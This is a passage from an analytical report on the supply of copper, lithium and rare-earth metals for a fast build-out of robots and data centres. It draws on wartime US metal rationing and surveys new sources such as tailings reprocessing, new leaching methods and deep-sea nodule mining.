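| Hand | Small NdFeB magnets with little dysprosium, and high gearing | Friction and a poorer sense of touch |
| Hip or shoulder | Ferrite magnets | Heavier, larger motors |
| Wheel | Magnet-free motor | Larger battery and often more copper |

Other industries could free up more magnet metal than robot makers could save. Small motors and electronics, including those in refrigerators and washing machines, account for 47% of NdPr demand, according to S&P Global. Ferrite magnets make motors heavier, but the extra weight matters little in a refrigerator. Switching a quarter of this demand to ferrite would free about 11,000 tonnes of NdPr metal a year, enough for 12 million average robots.

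### Iron and sodium in batteries

Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no nickel or cobalt, and by 2024 they had almost half of the electric-car battery market. They store less energy per kilogram than nickel-rich batteries and use more copper, 73% more on average according to S&P Global. Each cell has a lower voltage, so a pack needs more cells, each with its own copper foil.

If a robot's battery uses nickel-rich cells and contains 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms of copper, switching to cells without nickel or cobalt would add 0.4 to 1.1 kilograms of copper. For ten million robots a year, that is at most 11,000 tonnes, or 0.04% of world copper demand, which is well worth using to avoid nickel and cobalt.

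Lithium matters more for data centres that run on solar power. A one-gigawatt site needs 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run through a 14-hour night. At the 0.13 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour implied by the robot figures, those batteries contain about 1,800 tonnes of lithium.

| Solar-powered data centres built per year | Batteries | Lithium | Share of 290,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
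| 30 GW | 420 GWh | 55,000 tonnes | 19% |
| 100 GW | 1,400 GWh | 182,000 tonnes | 63% |

The case in the second row would take almost as many batteries as the world used in 2025, when demand passed 1,500 gigawatt-hours, according to the IEA. Cloudy days would require more storage or a backup generator.

Sodium-ion batteries replace the lithium with sodium, which is available from salt. They can also use aluminium foil on both electrodes, instead of copper on one, because sodium, unlike lithium, doesn't form an alloy with aluminium. In April 2025 the Chinese company CATL, the largest battery maker, announced a sodium cell that stores 175 watt-hours per kilogram, close to many lithium iron phosphate cells. Good nickel-rich cells store about 260. In Optimus's 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery, sodium cells would weigh about 4 kilograms more than nickel-rich ones. The extra weight would be noticeable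 in a robot but wouldn't matter in a stationary battery.

Every 100 gigawatt-hours of sodium batteries would save about 13,000 tonnes of lithium, or 4.5% of world output. Manufacturers still make far fewer sodium batteries than lithium ones, but they can adapt much of their lithium battery equipment to make them.

The prospect of substitution can also reduce future supply. The IEA reports that companies specializing in lithium cut investment by around 40% in 2025, which it attributes partly to changing battery preferences, low prices and uncertain policy. If builders then still needed lithium, fewer new mines would be under development.

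### The rare-earth price shock of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the year by about 40%. Shipments to Japan then stopped for several weeks during a territorial dispute. By mid-2011 export prices for neodymium and dysprosium oxides were more than ten times their level in early 2010.

Dudley Kingsnorth, an Australian rare-earth consultant, estimated that world demand for rare earths fell from about 125,000 tonnes of oxide in 2010 to 105,000 in 2011. Japan's imports roughly halved between 2010 and 2012. A 16% fall in world demand when prices rose tenfold implies a demand elasticity of only about 0.08, near the lower of the two values used for copper in the price table. The estimate is rough because prices rose less inside China, smugglers moved unrecorded metal, some buyers were using up their stocks, and the March 2011 earthquake disrupted Japanese industry.

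The quickest savings came from oil refining and glass polishing, not magnets. Oil refiners use lanthanum in catalysts that they replace continually, and within about a year their suppliers were selling versions with much less of it. Glass makers recycled their cerium polishing powder. Neither change would help robot makers much, since lanthanum and cerium can't replace neodymium or dysprosium.

Changes to motors took longer. In 2016, five years after prices peaked, Honda introduced a hybrid car whose motor had neodymium magnets with no heavy rare earths. By then the prices of neodymium and dysprosium had fallen by more than 80% from their peaks, and many users had gone back to rare earths. Refiners put lanthanum back into their catalysts because it improved petrol yields. Tesla had used magnet-free motors in its early cars but chose permanent magnets for the Model 3 in 2017. Magnet makers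 kept using grain-boundary diffusion, however, because dysprosium was still expensive enough to be worth saving.

Only a similarly large price rise would make much difference to a robot maker. NdPr oxide rose from about $74 to $120 a kilogram between December 2025 and mid-2026, which added about $50 to the cost of an average robot. Even a tenfold rise from $74 would add only around $720, so robot makers may not redesign their motors until they can't buy enough magnets.

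### What AI could speed up

AI systems could shorten the work needed before testing. They could compare thousands of motor shapes, simulate how each heats up, prepare the factory tooling and rewrite the technical documents. Wood Mackenzie lists redesign among the costs that hold back substitution, so cheap engineering labour could make many more changes worthwhile. It would also let companies redesign many products at once, including refrigerators and air conditioners whose makers have little reason to hurry.

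Tests of how a part ages are harder to speed up. Charging and discharging a battery 3,000 times takes about eight months if each cycle lasts two hours. Heat speeds up some kinds of ageing. A common rule of thumb is that each extra 10°C doubles the rate, so a test at 40°C above normal runs 16 times as fast and simulates ten years of service in under eight months. But enough heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and a heat test can miss failures caused by vibration and repeated bending. Testing a thousand motors together reveals rare faults sooner, but each motor still ages at the same rate.

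Builders could start using a part before its tests finish. An owner might accept a robot motor that lasts only two years if a replacement is cheap, and could test aluminium cables in a few data centres before using them everywhere. The danger is that some faults take time to appear. If production doubles every year and a new motor starts to fail after two years, about three-quarters of all robots built by then will have been made in those two years. If they all contain the faulty motor, the replacements could need more magnets than the new design saved.

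## How the United States found metal in the Second World War

Between 1941 and 1944 the United States took metal from civilian buyers, built smelters, collected scrap and redesigned products, all at the same time. *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the federal agency that directed the effort, shows that munitions output at constant prices rose slightly more than sevenfold in those three years, from $8.5 billion to $61.3 billion. Output nearly doubled every year, so the war is a useful test of how quickly a large economy can redirect metal.

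The table gives American output during the war. The aluminium and copper figures cover metal made from ore, while the steel figures include melted scrap.

| Year | Aluminium (tonnes) | Refined copper (tonnes) | Steel (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 149,000 | 916,000 | 48 |
| 1940 | 187,000 | 1,190,000 | 61 |
| 1941 | 280,000 | 1,270,000 | 75 |
| 1942 | 473,000 | 1,280,000 | 78 |
| 1943 | 835,000 | 1,250,000 | 81 |
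| 1944 | 704,000 | 1,110,000 | 82 |

Aluminium output rose 5.6-fold in four years, doubling about every 19 months. Copper output rose by 40% at most, and nearly all of that increase came before the United States entered the war in December 1941. Munitions makers still got the copper they needed, mainly from civilian users and from abroad.

### What civilians gave up

The War Production Board stopped production of civilian cars in February 1942 and of household refrigerators that spring. It also limited the materials factories could use. One order forbade manufacturers to put iron or steel into more than 400 products.

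These bans mostly reduced household purchases of durable goods such as cars and appliances, and people kept driving the cars they already had. After adjusting for inflation, spending on durable goods fell by 62% between 1941 and 1944, but total consumer spending fell by only 2%.

By 1944 the armed forces took well over half of each of the three main metals. The shares below combine the Board's figures for different products, weighted by the tonnage mills shipped. The copper column includes brass and other copper alloys.

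| Share of metal in 1944 | Steel | Copper | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 57% | 77% | 78% |
| Export, mostly to allies | 10% | 7% | 14% |
| Everything else | 33% | 16% | 8% |

"Everything else" included railways, farms and power companies, many of which also supported the war effort. The office responsible for consumer goods received less than 1.5% of the carbon steel.

We can estimate how much metal came from former buyers by assuming that they used the whole domestic supply in 1939 and only the share in the table's last row in 1944. The rest of the metal for war and export must then have come from an increase in supply.

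| | Metal for war and export in 1944 | From a larger supply | From former buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 55 million tonnes | 34 million (62%) | 21 million (38%) |
| Copper | 1.46 million tonnes | 0.79 million (54%) | 0.67 million (46%) |

Even without the 1944 shares, it is clear that the additional aluminium came mainly from increased smelting rather than from cuts in civilian use. Smelters made 686,000 tonnes more in 1943 than in 1939, when all American users consumed only 163,000 tonnes. If civilians had given up that entire amount, it would have been less than a fifth of the metal gained from both sources combined.

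Much of the extra steel came from existing furnaces. After a decade of depression, American steelworks ran at only about 65% of capacity in 1939, so they could make another 26 million tonnes a year. New furnaces had to provide only about 7 million of the extra 34 million tonnes. Rockoff (1995) argues in *From Plowshares to Swords* that idle resources mattered during the build-up before Pearl Harbor but relatively little once the country was fighting. The steel figures fit this account, since output grew by 27 million tonnes between 1939 and 1941 and by only 7 million in the next three years.

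### From an agency's allotment to a mill's order book

At first the government tried to allocate metal by ranking orders. A factory had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order, but officials gave almost everything the top rank because nobody wanted to be blamed for a late delivery. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the A-1 rating became little more than a "hunting license" for materials. The government added higher ranks, up to AAA, but these didn't increase the supply of metal.

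The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, rationed quantities instead. It covered steel, copper and aluminium. The theory was that nearly every weapon contained at least one of these metals, so limiting the three would hold all other demands to a feasible level.

1. Agencies such as the Navy and the War Department told the Board how much of each metal they needed.
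2. The Board estimated the next quarter's supply and divided it among the agencies. Their requests almost always exceeded it.
3. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors and gave each of them an allotment number, which served as a ration ticket.
4. The contractors passed part of their allotments, with the numbers, to their suppliers.
5. The mills accepted orders that carried a valid number and reported their shipments to the Board.

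Makers of common parts such as bolts and electric motors had too many customers to follow this chain, so they got their allotments directly from the Board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Board promised more metal than it expected to have, because some contractors always lacked the workers or machines to use their share.

The plan took effect partly in April 1943 and fully in July, when fourteen agencies were receiving quarterly allotments, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Landon-Lane and Rockoff think a shortage of people who understood materials control may explain the delay, even though the Board already had about 22,000 employees.

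Many historians credit the plan with the success of the mobilisation. Eliot Janeway, who wrote the most influential account, pointed out that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that the plan came too late to explain this, because by mid-1943 the government was starting to cut some programmes. They think munitions were slow to arrive mainly because factories take time to build, and that markets did much of the coordinating. The timing supports them, since munitions output rose by only 9% in 1944, the plan's first full year. The plan may still have improved the mix of weapons or prevented waste, which output totals don't measure.

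### Aluminium smelters and bauxite mines

The government paid for most of the expansion. Federal money covered $14 billion of the $21.8 billion spent on new plant and equipment across the economy in 1942. New aluminium smelters needed a great deal of electricity, and dams on the Columbia River and in the Tennessee Valley supplied much of it. Work on those dams had begun in the 1930s, so part of the lead time had passed before anyone needed the aluminium.

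Bauxite mining grew even faster than smelting. American mines, mainly in Arkansas, increased production almost fifteenfold, from about 430,000 tonnes in 1939 to 6.3 million in 1943. Companies knew where the ore was, and much of it lay close enough to the surface for open pits. Mining can evidently expand very quickly under those conditions.

Aircraft makers needed less aluminium than planners had expected, and about half the country's ingot capacity closed during 1944. Planners also overestimated the need for magnesium, which went into incendiary bombs, and monthly output fell from 42 million pounds in January 1944 to a planned 7.5 million in 1945. Private companies would have lost heavily on many of these plants, but the government bore much of the risk. Owners of new gallium plants fear similar losses today.

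A surplus of metal didn't prevent shortages of particular products. In the summer of 1944, aircraft companies expected an early victory in Europe and cut their orders for aluminium sheet, so the sheet mills let workers go. When the Germans counterattacked in December and orders returned, the country had plenty of ingots but too few people to roll them.

### Copper from abroad and from costly mines

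The United States found extra copper mainly by exporting less and importing more. In 1939 it exported 338,000 tonnes of refined copper and imported 15,000. In 1944 it exported 62,000 and imported 447,000. This change added 708,000 tonnes a year to domestic supply, while refining more ore added 194,000 and old scrap added 154,000. Some of the total went into stocks.

World copper mine output rose by only about 330,000 tonnes between 1939 and 1944, less than half of the change in American copper trade. Much of the copper the United States imported must therefore have been metal that other countries would otherwise have used, including European ones that the war had cut off from Latin American suppliers. Shipping it was risky because, for the first years of the war, submarines and other attackers sank Allied ships faster than shipyards could replace them.

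At home, the government tried to get more ore from mines that were too expensive to work at the ceiling price. Under the Premium Price Plan of 1942, each copper, lead or zinc mine received the ceiling price for metal up to a quota and a higher price for anything above it. The ceiling for copper was about 12 cents a pound and the standard premium was 5 cents. Paying that premium on all the copper that American mines produced in 1943, a million or so short tons, would have cost about $100 million. The government paid premiums only on production above the quotas, which kept the cost for all three metals to $64 million.

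The mines couldn't sustain their early gains. Monthly output from copper refineries rose 17% between December 1941 and July 1943 but was back below its starting level by February 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Refined Copper Production, United States Refineries for United States*. The CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* attributes the decline to a loss of skilled workers, too little machinery and a shortage of ore already prepared for extraction. By 1944 the Premium Price Plan was mostly keeping production from falling, and its cost rose to $82 million.

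Labour was probably the hardest of these problems to solve. Many miners left for war factories, which paid more. The army drafted others and later had to send some of them back. Zinc production fell by 15 to 20% in the last quarter of 1944 as mines and plants ran short of workers.

### Pots, pans and pennies

In July 1941 the government asked households to give up their aluminium pots for aircraft. The drive probably produced a few thousand tonnes of usable metal at most, and little of it could go into airframes, because pans contained mixed alloys and impurities. Popular histories say the drive collected 70,000 tons, which is hard to believe because the whole country recovered only 39,100 tonnes of aluminium from old scrap in 1941, slightly less than in 1940. Clean offcuts from factories were a much larger source, yielding 255,000 tonnes in 1943, compared with 30,000 from old scrap.

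The steel drives collected far more. A national campaign led by newspapers in the autumn of 1942 brought in about 5 million tons of iron and steel, equal to 6% of that year's steel output. Steel mills routinely melt scrap, so they could probably use most of it once dealers had sorted and cut it. Some of this scrap would have reached the mills without the campaign. The government had capped scrap prices, so dealers couldn't offer people more to clear out their barns, and appeals to patriotism partly substituted for a higher price.

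Historians often say that the scrap drives mattered more for morale than for production. The National WWII Museum's *Salvage For Victory* argues that their importance should not be overlooked. The historians seem right about pots and pans but too dismissive of steel scrap, which mills were still short of in 1944. That year, the Board used a surplus from Pacific shipyards to keep furnaces in the Midwest running.

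Some famous substitutions saved little metal. In 1943 the US Mint made nearly 1.1 billion one-cent coins from zinc-coated steel. A bronze cent contained just under 3 grams of copper, so the change saved about 3,200 tonnes, enough to supply the country for 16 hours. The steel coins rusted, and people mistook them for dimes. The Mint returned to copper alloy in 1944.

Larger substitutions moved shortages to other materials. Early in the war, manufacturers replaced tin, zinc and aluminium with lead because it was plentiful. The government's lead stockpile then shrank from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about one month's supply. Wood and textiles also became scarce, partly because they had replaced metals.

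### Treasury silver in the magnets at Oak Ridge

The most unusual substitution was silver for copper in the magnet coils at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Manhattan Project separated uranium for the atomic bomb there in machines called calutrons, which used enormous electromagnets to bend beams of uranium ions. The coils would have needed thousands of tonnes of copper. Defence projects already needed far more copper than the country had, according to a memoir by General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025).

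Silver conducts electricity about 6% better than copper but weighs 17% more for the same volume, so 11 tonnes of silver can replace 10 of copper. In August 1942 an officer from the project asked the Treasury for a loan of silver. An official there objected when he spoke of silver in tons, because the Treasury measured it in ounces, according to *Electromagnetic separation of isotopes at Oak Ridge* (2011), a history from the Y-12 plant, which housed the calutrons.

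*Bullion to B-fields*, the physicist Cameron Reed's study of project records, found that the army withdrew over 14,000 tons of silver bullion between October 1942 and September 1944, and that contractors made it into coils and busbars. The total usually given is 14,700 short tons (13,300 tonnes), about half of what the world's silver mines now produce in a year. The silver replaced roughly 12,000 tonnes of copper, equal to 0.7% of American copper use in 1943.

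The Treasury could spare the silver because it was lying in vaults as bullion and because a magnet doesn't use up its metal. Guards watched the silver until workers had installed it, and staff weighed it before and after each stage of processing. After the war, workers took the machines apart and swept the workshops for scraps. All but 67 tons went back to the Treasury over the following years, according to Y-12's *Our Hidden Past*. The rest stayed in magnets that separated isotopes for medical research until 1970.

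Myers, in *Manhattan Project*, puts the total loss at 36 thousandths of 1%, or about 5 tonnes. Another common figure, one thirty-six-thousandth of 1%, would be less than 4 kilograms. That is implausibly little for so much melting and machining, and the figure is probably a garbled version of the larger one.

### What a modern buildout could copy

American civilians and other non-war users gave up about 70% of the copper they had used in 1939. If the world's other copper buyers did the same today, they would free about 19 million tonnes a year, enough for 470 gigawatts of data centres in addition to the 30 now expected. Construction would have to double four times to use that much copper, which would take four years at the fast growth rate and twelve at the slow one. The 19 million tonnes is also nearly three times what buyers would give up if the price quadrupled, assuming the higher of the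 two elasticities used earlier.

That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Few governments could stop car production to make room for data centres, and voters who accepted shortages to win a war might not accept them for this. Even in wartime the Board preferred persuasion, and in 1944 it seized materials or property only 7 times, while other agencies did so 46 times. Households could also put off buying cars for three or four years because the old ones still ran, but after ten years many of those cars would have needed replacing.

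Importing metal would not help a worldwide buildout, though it would help a single country that could outbid the others. Idle capacity also helps less now. Copper smelters have spare capacity but are short of concentrate, and copper mining has no idle capacity comparable to the unused furnaces of 1939.

Wartime factories could also change products more easily than a magnet factory could. A mill that rolled sheet for cars could roll plate for ships, and brass mills could reuse the brass from fired cartridge cases. The government could control most war production by rationing three common metals, but a modern rationing system would also have to track minor metals such as dysprosium and gallium.

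AI could remove some of the limits on the wartime effort. Software could probably do much of the paperwork for rationing, and robots could replace the miners who left for better jobs. Robots would help less at mines that lacked developed ore, at least until they had dug the shafts and cleared the waste rock.

New plants would still take metal before they supplied any. In 1942, construction accounted for 29% of American spending on munitions and war construction. The Board reports that output of raw materials and munitions rose as building work finished and released workers and supplies. In a buildout that doubled every year, builders would have to start each round of plants before finishing the last, so construction might never free up workers and supplies for production.

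## Tailings, low-grade ores and seabed nodules

The wartime premium made it worthwhile for American copper mines to dig ore that would otherwise have lost money. A high market price has the same effect, because it turns waste rock into ore. The dividing line is the cut-off grade, the metal content below which rock costs more to process than its metal is worth:

cut-off grade = cost per tonne of rock / (metal price × share recovered)

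If digging and processing a tonne of rock costs $20, copper sells for $12,175 a tonne and the plant recovers 85% of it, the cut-off grade is 0.19%. If miners have to move the rock anyway to reach richer ore, only the processing cost counts, and at $12 a tonne the cut-off would be 0.12%.

### How much rock a tonne of copper needs

If plants recovered all the copper in the ore, producing a tonne of metal would take 200 tonnes of ore at a grade of 0.5%, or 400 tonnes at 0.25%. The table assumes that plants recover 85%, that miners remove two tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore, and that processing a tonne of ore takes 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 0.6 cubic metres of fresh water. These values are plausible for a large open pit, but mines vary widely.

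| For one tonne of copper | Ore at 0.5% | Ore at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Ore | 235 tonnes | 470 tonnes |
| Waste rock | 470 tonnes | 940 tonnes |
| Electricity for processing | 4.7 MWh | 9.4 MWh |
| Fresh water | 140 m³ | 280 m³ |

The electricity needed to process poor ore probably wouldn't stop a buildout from using it. Producing the 4 million tonnes of copper in 100 gigawatts of data centres would take 1.9 billion tonnes of ore containing 0.25% copper. Processing that much ore in a year would draw about 4.3 gigawatts, a small fraction of what the data centres would use.

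Water can be harder to get, since many of the largest copper deposits are in dry mountains. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater and pumping it up 3,000 metres takes roughly 15 kilowatt-hours. Supplying a mine this way would add almost half to the electricity it needs for processing.

### Which mining costs would robots lower?

Flanagan counts 13,000 workers at American copper mines and plants, which produced 1 million tonnes of copper in 2025. If each worker costs $120,000 a year, labour costs about $1,600 per tonne of copper, not counting contractors.

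In a plan published by London South East (2015), a British financial website, a company proposed to spend $650 million on an underground mine that would produce 45,000 tonnes of copper a year for 17 years. Repaying that capital at 8% interest would cost about $1,600 per tonne of copper, or perhaps $2,200 after inflation.

The next table adds rough assumptions about the other costs and how far each might fall if AI systems and robots did most of the work.

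| Cost per tonne of copper | Now | Assumed fall | With automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $1,600 | 80% | $320 |
| Energy | $800 | None | $800 |
| Equipment, supplies and smelting | $2,400 | 25% | $1,800 |
| Capital | $2,200 | 30% | $1,540 |
| Total | $7,000 | 36% | $4,460 |

Capital costs fall in this example because robots would also build the mine. Energy might become more expensive, since data centres would compete with mines for electricity.

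If the cost of handling poor rock also fell by 36%, from $20 to $12.80 a tonne, the cut-off would drop from 0.19% to 0.12%. Savings on mine labour would account for only half of that drop. The rise in the copper price from a 2025 average of about $9,700 to $12,175 has already lowered the cut-off by 20%.

Many copper deposits have a rich core surrounded by a larger volume of poorer rock, so lowering the cut-off grade can turn a lot of rock into ore. It adds much less to next year's output, because a mill can grind only so many tonnes a day. If the mill is already full, ore with half the copper content halves its copper output. Flanagan lists lower ore grades among the reasons production suffered at several American mines in 2025. To get more copper each year from poorer rock, owners have to build more mills or leach the rock in heaps.

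### The copper left in tailings

Tailings have already been mined and finely ground, which saves much of the cost of processing them. There is no reliable count of the copper they contain, but past production allows a rough estimate. Mines had produced about 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015 and have added roughly 200 million since. If plants recovered 80 to 85% of the copper in their ore, they left 140 to 200 million tonnes in the tailings, or five to seven years of world demand. Heaps of waste rock, which was below the cut-off grade when miners dug it up, contain additional copper.

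If the original ore averaged 1% copper, the tailings contain 0.15 to 0.2%. Reprocessing 1% of the tailings each year and recovering half their copper would yield 0.7 to 1 million tonnes, but plants would have to handle about a billion tonnes of tailings. The remaining copper is also harder to extract, because the grains the first plant missed are often very fine, oxidised or still locked inside rock.

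It is usually better to recover copper before it reaches the tailings pond. At Kamoa-Kakula in the Democratic Republic of Congo, concentrators recovered 87.1% of the copper in the first half of 2023, according to Metals Wire's *Ivanhoe Mines unlocks increased copper production potential at Kamoa-Kakula complex*. After promising tests, the mine's owner aimed to raise recovery to the mid-90% range. Its co-chairman, Robert Friedland, said in *Ivanhoe eyes higher copper production following metallurgical test breakthrough* that annual output could then exceed 700,000 tonnes.

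To reach a recovery rate of 95%, the plant would have to capture about 60% of the copper it was losing. This would raise output by 9%, or nearly 60,000 tonnes if total output reached 700,000 tonnes. That is well under half of what the mine lost to disruptions in 2025. Most mines would also gain less per tonne of ore, because Kamoa-Kakula's ore and tailings are unusually rich.

### A 10% gain at existing mines

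World mines produce 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so a 10% gain across existing operations would add 2.3 million. Some mining engineers argue that better processing, old tailings and lower cut-off grades could deliver that 10%, but they put it at 2.5 to 3 million tonnes. Their higher figure fits refined production of 29 million tonnes, which includes scrap that better mining wouldn't increase.

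Even 2.3 million tonnes would be difficult to get from better recovery alone. At 85% recovery, mines lose about 4 million tonnes of copper a year, and they would have to capture more than half of it. They could also process more ore. Simulations for the Toromocho mine in Peru suggested that changes to its grinding mills could let it process 14% more ore. The mills would grind the ore more coarsely, which would reduce copper recovery by about 1%, but better use of the flotation equipment could make up for that.

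McKinsey's *Bridging the copper supply gap* estimates that one such method, grind-circuit roughing, could add 1.2 to 4.6 million tonnes of copper a year by 2032. The method floats off some of the copper before the mill has ground all the ore finely. An owner can use the freed mill capacity to process more ore or to grind the same ore more finely and recover more of its copper. The top of McKinsey's range is slightly more than all the copper that mines now lose, so reaching it would require processing more ore. That would exhaust deposits sooner and require more trucks and shovels.

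An existing mine has roads, power and a workforce, and often most of the permits it needs. Adding equipment might therefore take one to three years, depending on how much the owner has to rebuild. Doing this at hundreds of mines at once would take longer unless manufacturers could quickly make more mills, pumps and flotation cells.

### New ways to leach old heaps

Acid dissolves copper from oxide ore fairly easily. It works slowly on chalcopyrite, the most common copper mineral, because a film forms on the surface and blocks the acid. Companies are trying to overcome this with heat, bacteria and chemical additives, which could also release copper from heaps they stopped leaching years ago.

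The American company Freeport-McMoRan has gone beyond trials, and by June 2024 it was extracting an extra 91,000 tonnes of copper a year with new leaching methods, according to Engineering News' *Freeport-McMoRan is looking for ways to expand copper production, CEO says*. The Star's *Freeport-McMoRan looking for ways to expand copper production* (2024) gives a target of as much as 363,000 tonnes a year. Chief executive Kathleen Quirk compares the potential to a large new mine. The target equals 1.6% of world mine production, or enough copper for 9 gigawatts of data centres.

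Output on this scale is better evidence than a high recovery rate in a laboratory. A test column is small, so it is easy to keep warm and evenly wet, whereas acid can bypass large parts of a commercial heap. A heap may also leach for years before its owner knows what share of the copper will come out.

More leaching would also need more sulphuric acid, which is already scarce. About a fifth of world copper production depends on it, according to The Northern Miner's *RANKED* (2026).

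### Collecting nodules from the seabed

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps that lie loose on the deep seabed. Companies are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In the best-surveyed areas of one company's blocks there, each square metre holds 12.8 kilograms of nodules, according to The Northern Miner's *The Metals Co. posts first deep-sea resource*. The nodules contain about 30% manganese, 1.3% nickel, 1.2% copper and 0.2% cobalt.

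The Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC) plans to send a collector vehicle across the seabed and lift the nodules through a pipe to a ship, the Hidden Gem. Mining Technology's *NORI-D polymetallic nodule project* describes the processing on land, where a kiln and an electric furnace would produce an alloy of nickel, copper and cobalt, along with a manganese product. Refiners would then add sulphur to the alloy and separate it into copper cathodes and compounds of nickel and cobalt.

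TMC plans to collect 10.8 million tonnes of wet nodules a year. Engineering News' *TMC touts $23.6bn NPV as it seeks to validate deep-sea mining potential* reports that these would yield 97,000 tonnes of nickel, 70,000 of copper, 7,400 of cobalt and 2.39 million of manganese. The copper equals 0.3% of world mine production and would supply less than 2 gigawatts of data centres. Collecting the nodules would clear at least 840 square kilometres of seabed a year. Getting 4 million tonnes of copper a year this way would take 57 such operations and clear about 48,000 square kilometres annually.

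Nodules would add more to nickel and cobalt supply, but a buildout can use much less of those metals by choosing lithium iron phosphate batteries.

The company plans to collect about 1 million tonnes of nodules in 2028 and 11 million in 2031, according to Edison Group's *The Metals Company* (2026). The first million tonnes would contain enough recoverable copper for less than a fifth of a gigawatt of data centres. The company says in *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) that it will start with a simpler, cheaper collection system and add a second ship later. It had $123 million of cash and credit in September and was seeking US government money for a processing plant in Texas. The first nodules may go to an existing plant in Japan, which its owner would have to modify.

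### Who can permit seabed mining?

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulates mining in international waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States hasn't joined the Convention and claims the power under a 1980 law to license its own companies. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, published a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together (NOAA, 2026).

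TMC's American subsidiary applied the next day, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). It asked for 65,000 square kilometres, some of which overlaps areas where TMC subsidiaries hold ISA exploration contracts. NOAA announced in August (*Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026) that the application contained the required information, but this is not an approval.

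NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify that TMC has the money, technology and plan to do the work. The agency must then complete an environmental review before deciding on the permit. TMC had expected to finish the process by the first quarter of 2027. In November its chief executive said the company could have the permit within a year. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that a senior NOAA official gave the same timetable.

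The ISA's annual assembly ended in July without agreeing a code for commercial mining, and more than 45 countries now support a moratorium, according to finanzen.at's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). The ISA did extend the exploration contract of TMC's subsidiary NORI, as PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports. Earlier in July, an international tribunal had ordered the ISA to respect due process when considering the extension, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026).

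Legal 500 points out that even if the US grants a permit, opponents could sue under American environmental law or use the laws of other countries. TMC's plan to process nodules in Japan may be vulnerable to legal challenge because Japan belongs to the Convention.

The United States is also leasing seabed in its own waters. In November it auctioned two areas off American Samoa, and one company bought both at the minimum price of $3 million each. Van Dyke (2026), in *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*, notes that government researchers had recovered only about 25 nodules in their 2026 survey. The available data suggest that nodules there have lower metal contents than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

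### Damage to the seabed

Environmental groups want a moratorium until scientists understand the risks better. Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace* reports their warning that damage could last for centuries. It can last for decades, since researchers who returned to the site of a 1979 collecting test 44 years later could still see the machine's tracks. Some small animals had come back, but larger animals that live attached to the seabed were still rare. After a larger test in 2022, scientists found about a third fewer small animals in the tracks. The longer-term effects of the sediment the machines stir up are less certain.

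Mining companies reply that collecting nodules is less harmful than mining nickel on land because it requires no blasting, clears no forest and leaves no heaps of waste rock. The comparison is fair only if nodules replace land mining, and in a fast buildout companies would probably do both. Many animals live on the nodules, which take millions of years to form, so collecting them would permanently destroy those animals' habitat.

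NOAA's representative at the November conference called for independent research and public monitoring data. These could reveal damage early enough to stop an operation from expanding, but they wouldn't restore areas already mined.

### Japan's rare-earth mud

Japan is trying to mine seabed mud for rare earths. In early 2026 the drilling ship Chikyu lifted about 50 tonnes of it from a depth of around 5,700 metres near the island of Minamitorishima. According to Nation Thailand's *Japan targets rare earth mining from deep Pacific seabed mud* (2026), the crew joined about 600 pipes, each 10 metres long. A device at the bottom enclosed the mud and mixed it with seawater so it could flow up to the ship.

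Dysprosium makes up 4.6% of the rare earths in the seabed mud near Minamitorishima, and neodymium 18.4%, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan finds vital rare earths in Minamitorishima seabed mud*. Dysprosium's share is almost six times its share of the rare earths mined worldwide. But MarineLink's *Japan Finds Rare Earth Mud Near Remote Island* (2026) reports that the Japanese government hasn't disclosed the total amount of rare earths in the mud.

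The next trial, in February 2027, is meant to lift 350 tonnes of mud a day for a month. Japan's industry ministry estimates that a profitable operation would need 3,500 tonnes a day. Assuming the mud contains 0.3% rare earths and refiners recover all of them, 300 days at that rate would yield about 145 tonnes of dysprosium and 580 tonnes of neodymium. The dysprosium would equal 5% of world sales and be enough for 2.5 million average robots, but the neodymium would be enough for only about 600,000.

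The Japan News' *Japan Deep-Sea Drilling Ship Chikyu Extracts Rare Earth Mud* (2026) puts the deposit at at least 16 million tonnes of rare earths. Mining it all at the assumed rate would take 5,000 years, so a larger deposit would not increase supply in the next decade. The government hopes for commercial production from 2028, but it does not plan to finish studying whether mining would be profitable until March that year. It would then need larger ships and more equipment to dry the mud, so production seems more likely to start in the early 2030s.

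### Tonnes and dates

The ranking below puts the largest copper source first. The dates are estimates based on the assumption that companies start work soon and TMC gets its permit.

| Source | Extra metal per year | Share of world supply | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% gain at existing mines | 2.3 million tonnes of copper | 10% of mine production | First plants in 2028, full gain after 2030 |
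| Old tailings | 0.7–1 million tonnes of copper | 3–4% of mine production | Early 2030s |
| Freeport's new leaching | 363,000 tonnes of copper | 1.6% of mine production | A quarter of this by 2024, the rest around 2030 |
| TMC's nodules | 70,000 tonnes of copper | 0.3% of mine production | Small amounts in 2028, full rate in 2031 |
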